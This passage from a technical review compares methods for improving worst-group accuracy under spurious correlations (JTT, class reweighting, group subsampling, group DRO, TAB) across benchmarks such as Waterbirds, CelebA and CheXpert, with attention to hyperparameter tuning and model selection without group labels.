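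| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class reweighting | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Class subsampling | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Group reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
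| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

JTT led ERM on Waterbirds by 14.1 points in the paper that introduced it, but by only 0.1 points in this comparison. JTT's accuracy hardly changed between the two studies (86.7% and 85.6%), while ERM's rose from 72.6% to 85.5%. On CelebA, ERM gained 32.5 points, and JTT went from leading by 33.9 points to trailing by 4.1.

Both teams tuned ERM by worst-group accuracy, so the selection rule doesn't explain the difference. Regularization probably explains much of it. Liu and colleagues gave JTT a strong ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty on Waterbirds but trained ERM with the default of 0.0001. Idrissi and colleagues' best ERM models used 0.001 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. When they allowed only the default penalty and no early stopping, ERM's mean fell by 9.4 points to 64.1%, close to the 61.3% average of Liu and colleagues' ERM results. The stronger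 baseline didn't depend on a single lucky combination of settings, since even the fifth best reached 79.4% on Waterbirds.

An equal budget still favours methods with fewer settings. On the image datasets, the search covered 3 learning rates, 5 penalties and 7 batch sizes, or 105 combinations for ERM. JTT adds 6 upweighting factors and 3 lengths for the first round, for a total of 1,890. Fifty draws can cover almost half of ERM's combinations but less than 3% of JTT's, so a longer search might have found a better JTT model. But a developer with limited computing time has the same difficulty. JTT also took 74 minutes per epoch, against 39 for ERM.

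Small differences in the table mean little. On MultiNLI, the three classes are almost the same size, so class subsampling removes only 309 of the 206,175 examples. ERM, class reweighting and class subsampling are therefore nearly identical there, yet their results range from 64.9% to 68.0%. The search and random variation alone can evidently produce a three-point gap on one dataset.

### What balancing the classes achieves

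Class reweighting needs no group labels, no second model and no extra settings, and its mean is two points higher than JTT's. Its gains over ERM depend on how much it changes the data. On MultiNLI, it changes almost nothing and gains 0.4 points. On Waterbirds, it raises the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 2.5% but lowers the share of landbirds on water from 3.8% to 2.5%. The background still matches the bird in 95% of the reweighted data, and the gain is only 0.6 points. On CelebA, the share of blond men rises from 0.9% to 2.9%, and accuracy rises by 3.2 points. The largest gain, 6.2 points, is on CivilComments, where reweighting raises toxic comments from 11% of the data to half.

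CivilComments is also the only dataset on which JTT clearly beats ERM, and its result there is almost the same as that of class reweighting. This is expected, because the error set consists almost entirely of toxic comments.

Discarding examples to balance the classes works much less well. On CivilComments, it removes 87% of the non-toxic comments, and Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the smallest groups may lose too many of their few examples. Subsampling by group, however, keeps the whole smallest group. It gave the best result on Waterbirds with only 224 images. On CelebA, it used 5,548 of the 162,770 images and came within 1.3 points of group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either these tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the data that subsampling discards.

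Group DRO has a clear advantage only on MultiNLI, where it beats the next best method by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that the correlation in MultiNLI is so mild that removing it through full balancing helps less than the lost data hurts, whereas group DRO can adjust its weights gradually.

### Twenty algorithms on twelve datasets

*Change is Hard* covers more kinds of data. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random hyperparameter combinations, then retrained the best one with three random seeds.

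They separate the types of shift by splitting an input *x* into core features *x*<sub>core</sub>, which define the class, and an attribute *a*, such as the background. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of class *y* as a product of three factors:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which should stay the same on new data. Spurious correlation and attribute imbalance distort the second factor, and class imbalance distorts the third. In Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds but only 26% of all birds appear on water. Ignoring the bird itself, a water background therefore raises the probability of "waterbird" from 23% to 85%, a factor of 0.95/0.26 ≈ 3.7. A fourth type of shift, attribute generalization, occurs when some attribute values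 never appear in training, so reweighting the data cannot supply them.

Each cell in the next table gives worst-group accuracy, first with group labels on the validation data and then without them. Without those labels, Yang and colleagues chose models by worst-class accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the class where it does worst. SC stands for spurious correlation, AI for attribute imbalance, CI for class imbalance and AG for attribute generalization. The means are calculated from the rows.

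| Dataset | Shift | ERM | CVaR | LfF | JTT | Class reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | SC | 82.1 / 82.1 | 82.6 / 83.5 | 72.6 / 72.3 | 82.6 / 82.6 | 83.1 / 83.1 |
| CelebA | SC, CI | 57.6 / 57.6 | 62.2 / 60.2 | 53.0 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 48.3 | 81.5 / 69.6 |
| Waterbirds | SC, AI, CI | 69.1 / 69.1 | 75.5 / 75.5 | 74.7 / 75.0 | 71.0 / 71.2 | 72.5 / 71.9 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | CI | 80.4 / 80.4 | 65.6 / 65.6 | 84.1 / 84.0 | 83.8 / 83.8 | 84.0 / 84.0 |
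| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | AI, CI | 41.7 / 41.7 | 50.2 / 50.2 | 13.7 / 13.7 | 60.4 / 60.4 | 73.8 / 73.7 |
| CivilComments | AI, CI | 63.2 / 63.2 | 68.7 / 62.9 | 50.3 / 42.2 | 64.3 / 51.0 | 69.9 / 59.3 |
| MultiNLI | AI | 69.5 / 66.4 | 63.0 / 48.2 | 63.6 / 57.3 | 68.4 / 65.1 | 67.8 / 64.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | AI | 68.5 / 68.6 | 67.5 / 68.0 | 62.1 / 62.2 | 66.6 / 64.9 | 67.4 / 67.0 |
| NICO++ (objects in six contexts) | AI, CI, AG | 40.0 / 35.0 | 31.7 / 27.8 | 28.3 / 28.8 | 32.2 / 30.6 | 25.0 / 25.0 |
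| ImageNetBG (swapped backgrounds) | AG | 76.8 / 76.8 | 74.8 / 74.8 | 70.1 / 70.1 | 77.0 / 77.0 | 76.8 / 76.8 |
| Mean | | 64.9 / 64.1 | 64.2 / 61.7 | 57.3 / 55.9 | 67.2 / 63.5 | 70.2 / 67.5 |

The table omits CXRMultisite and Living17 because the paper's summary figures for them differ from the worst-group accuracies in its detailed results. On CXRMultisite, whose smallest group makes up 0.2% of the training data, the detailed results show worst-group accuracy close to zero for every method that trains without group labels. LfF has the highest, at 5.4%.

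Yang and colleagues conclude that existing algorithms help against spurious correlation and class imbalance, but hardly at all against attribute imbalance or attribute generalization. The results for the detection methods support the claim about where algorithms help less well than the claim about where they don't. On MetaShift, the only dataset with spurious correlation alone, JTT and CVaR improve on ERM by half a point with validation labels, and LfF is almost ten points worse. JTT's two large gains are on CelebA and CheXpert, which both have strong class imbalance, and class reweighting gains much more on both. With validation labels, class reweighting beats JTT on seven of the ten datasets.

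JTT's lead over ERM on Waterbirds is also small in Yang and colleagues' study (1.9 points), but this time because JTT fell to about ERM's level; in Idrissi and colleagues' study, ERM had risen to JTT's. Yang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size but not the ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty, and the original JTT recipe included a strong penalty. Both benchmarks show that JTT's advantage is fragile, but neither establishes how well JTT would do if each method had its best possible settings.

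In another experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a network's earlier layers and its final classifier separately, each with or without balanced data. Balancing the classifier's data raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance, but did not raise it under attribute imbalance. Balancing the earlier layers' data raised it by 1.1 points under attribute imbalance and slightly lowered it under the other shifts. These results suggest that features learned by ERM are good enough for only some shifts, which limits what last-layer retraining can achieve.

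### What the gain on chest X-rays costs

JTT's largest gain in this benchmark is on CheXpert, where the task is to decide whether an X-ray shows any abnormality. Precision here means the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, and the last column gives the lower value of the two classes:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Lower precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 41.7% | 88.6% | 42.3% |
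| JTT | 60.4% | 75.2% | 23.0% |
| Class reweighting | 73.8% | 79.2% | 28.6% |

JTT raises worst-group accuracy by 18.7 points and lowers average accuracy by 13.4. Class reweighting does better than JTT on all three measures, so most of JTT's loss in average accuracy isn't necessary to achieve its gain in worst-group accuracy.

In 10,000 CheXpert X-rays, about 1,000 belong to the rarer class. The reported scores imply that ERM assigns about 1,070 X-rays to that class and is right about 450 of them, while JTT assigns about 2,970 and is right about 680. JTT therefore finds about 230 more of the rare cases but makes about 1,670 more false predictions of that class. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off on several datasets, where models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision and less reliable probabilities. Whether JTT is an improvement on CheXpert depends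 on whether missed cases or false predictions do more harm.

Average accuracy is a poor guide here too, because a model that always predicted the common class would be right about 90% of the time, more often than a model trained with ERM.

The size of a method's lead also depends on the baseline. In the 2025 comparison by Li and colleagues, JTT had the same worst-group accuracy on CheXpert but led ERM by 29.2 points, because their ERM model was weaker. Their own method, NSF, reached 70.2%, below the 73.8% that class reweighting reached in *Change is Hard*. The 2026 papers on POTER and on blurring do not settle how the detection methods rank.

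### Tuning by average accuracy

Every result above that uses validation group labels assumes that someone has already identified the spurious attribute. Liu and colleagues tested what happens without that knowledge by choosing hyperparameters according to average validation accuracy:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
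|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

All six results in the "average" columns are below those of ERM tuned for the worst group (72.6% and 47.2%), because average accuracy depends little on small groups. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training data, so even a rise from 0% to 100% accuracy on that group adds less than a point to average accuracy on data with similar proportions. JTT's successful settings lower average accuracy by 7.6 points, so tuning for the highest average rules them out. Liu and colleagues found that such tuning typically led to weaker regularization and longer training, which let the network memorize the minority examples.

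The same change of rule lowered the mean worst-group accuracy of every method that Idrissi and colleagues tested:

| Method | Tuned for worst group | Tuned for average |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class reweighting | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Without validation group labels, JTT does worse than ERM. ERM with group labels only for validation (73.5%) also beats group DRO with group labels only for training (65.6%). Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter most for model selection. This helps anyone who can label a small validation set, but it undermines the claim that these methods work without group labels.

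### Worst-class accuracy as a substitute

Class labels are always available, so a developer can choose the model with the highest worst-class accuracy instead. Yang and colleagues compared this rule with 13 others for deciding when to stop training. The table gives the loss of worst-group accuracy, in points, compared with stopping at the best possible moment according to the test data:

| Stop at the highest | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Waterbirds | Mean of 12 datasets |
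|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | −5.0 | −0.4 | −3.2 | −1.9 | −0.8 | −2.4 |
| Mean of the class accuracies | −4.4 | −1.3 | −3.5 | −3.7 | −1.3 | −3.4 |
| AUC | −12.2 | −10.4 | −8.2 | −4.4 | −2.6 | −6.7 |
| Average accuracy | −18.6 | −30.9 | −13.7 | −3.7 | −7.2 | −10.2 |

Worst-class accuracy is clearly the best of the four on average. It works almost perfectly on CheXpert, where the main problem is a rare class. Yang and colleagues report that, for their algorithms overall, models selected this way score less than two points below models selected with validation group labels.

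Some of the methods that need the help most lose far more than that average. With worst-class selection, JTT fell from 66.0% to 48.3% on CelebA and from 64.3% to 51.0% on CivilComments. These drops are much larger than the losses in the table, probably because the table concerns only the stopping point, while these results also depend on the choice of hyperparameters. Over the ten datasets in the earlier table, JTT is 2.3 points ahead of ERM when validation labels are available and 0.6 points behind when they are not. Class reweighting stays more than three points ahead in both cases.

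Choosing the model with the highest worst-class accuracy can fail on CelebA, where men make up only 5.7% of the blond class. Suppose model A correctly classifies 95% of blond women and 45% of blond men, while the figures for model B are 90% and 80%. Accuracy on the blond class is then 92.1% for A and 89.4% for B. If both models are more accurate on the other class, this rule selects A, although its worst-group accuracy is 35 points lower. Worst-class accuracy can reveal a neglected class, but a small group within a class barely affects it.

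The small loss on Waterbirds is misleading for a different reason. Its validation set is much better balanced than its training set, so worst-class accuracy already gives the minority groups extra influence. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues warn that using this validation set unchanged leaks group information into model selection. They weight its examples to match the group proportions in the training set. This requires group labels, but it gives a more realistic test of a method that will have none.

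### The price of unawareness

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measure the cost of tuning without group labels as a ratio, the price of unawareness (PoU):

$$\text{PoU}=\frac{\max_{\gamma}\,\text{WGA}(\gamma)}{\text{WGA}(\gamma_{\text{avg}})}$$

WGA(*γ*) is the worst-group test accuracy with hyperparameters *γ*, and *γ*<sub>avg</sub> are the hyperparameters with the highest average validation accuracy. A value of 1 means that tuning without group labels does not lower worst-group accuracy, and a value of 2 means that it halves it.

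Applied to Liu and colleagues' results, the formula gives these approximate values:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| LfF | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| JTT | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The true values could be somewhat higher because Liu and colleagues chose the better model by validation accuracy, whereas the definition uses the best result on test data.

The ratio doesn't measure how well a method performs. A method that reaches 50% worst-group accuracy with every setting has a perfect PoU of 1, while one that ranges from 60% to 90% can have a PoU of 1.5 even though it is better with every setting. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues discard settings that give zero worst-group accuracy, because the ratio would be infinite, so the measure leaves out the most complete failures. They add a second measure, the mean worst-group accuracy over all the settings in the search, which estimates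 what a developer can expect without careful tuning.

### TAB

Their method, targeted augmentations for bias mitigation (TAB), avoids the tuning problem by having no settings of its own:

1. Train a network and record every training example's loss at every epoch.
2. Within each class, divide these loss histories into two clusters with *k*-means, which assigns each history to the nearer of two averages.
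3. Add random copies of examples from the smaller cluster until both clusters are the same size.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the enlarged dataset.

Unlike JTT, TAB can train its first network to the end because it uses each example's loss history. An example whose loss fell late has a different history from one whose loss fell immediately, even if both losses end near zero.

If the clusters matched the groups in Waterbirds exactly, the new dataset would have 1,057 waterbirds and 3,498 landbirds on each background. The background would then carry no information about the bird. The classes would still be unbalanced, with 23% waterbirds, because TAB balances only within each class.

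*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* reports significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several tasks without a severe loss of average accuracy. On Even-Odd, a task with red and green digits, TAB copied more than half of the minority examples. The experiments on CelebA used only 15% of the training images, to make an exhaustive search feasible for the methods that needed one.

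TAB trains two networks, stores a loss for every example at every epoch, and can double the size of the training set. It also assumes two clusters per class and balances them equally, though nobody has to tune these choices. It still has ordinary settings such as the learning rate and ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty, which the researchers chose by ERM's validation accuracy. A loss history also doesn't obviously distinguish rare examples from mislabelled ones. A mislabelled landbird on land would also have a loss that stays high and falls late, so TAB would probably copy it.

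### Other pretrained models and missing tests

The choice of pretrained network can matter more than the choice of method. Yang and colleagues tested this on CivilComments with five language models, selecting by worst-class accuracy. The last column shows DFR, which balances only the classes when group labels are missing:

| Language model | ERM | JTT | DFR with balanced classes |
|---|---|---|---|
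| BERT | 65.6% | 69.6% | 62.4% |
| SciBERT | 61.1% | 58.3% | 62.5% |
| RoBERTa | 61.0% | 58.0% | 61.6% |
| DistilBERT | 51.8% | 55.1% | 61.8% |
| GPT-2 | 14.7% | 49.0% | 51.7% |

With GPT-2, JTT improves greatly on ERM but remains below ERM with BERT. It lowers worst-group accuracy with two of the five models. These figures are uncertain, because JTT reaches 69.6% with BERT here but only 51.0% in the main comparison, under what appear to be the same conditions.

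On Waterbirds, a vision transformer trained with ERM reached 49.4% worst-group accuracy after pretraining on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and 82.7% after pretraining on 3.6 billion Instagram images. JTT raised the first figure by 3.2 points and lowered the second by 1.5. With the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 26.5% to 44.4%, but DFR with balanced classes reached 77.4%.

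The experiments used all of these models as classifiers, including GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Neither benchmark covers large language models that generate text, vision-language models that answer questions about images, or reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. There are few comparable tests on such models, so there is little basis for extending these rankings to them. Neither benchmark adds label errors, and Yang and colleagues name possible mislabelling of classes and attributes as a limitation of their study.
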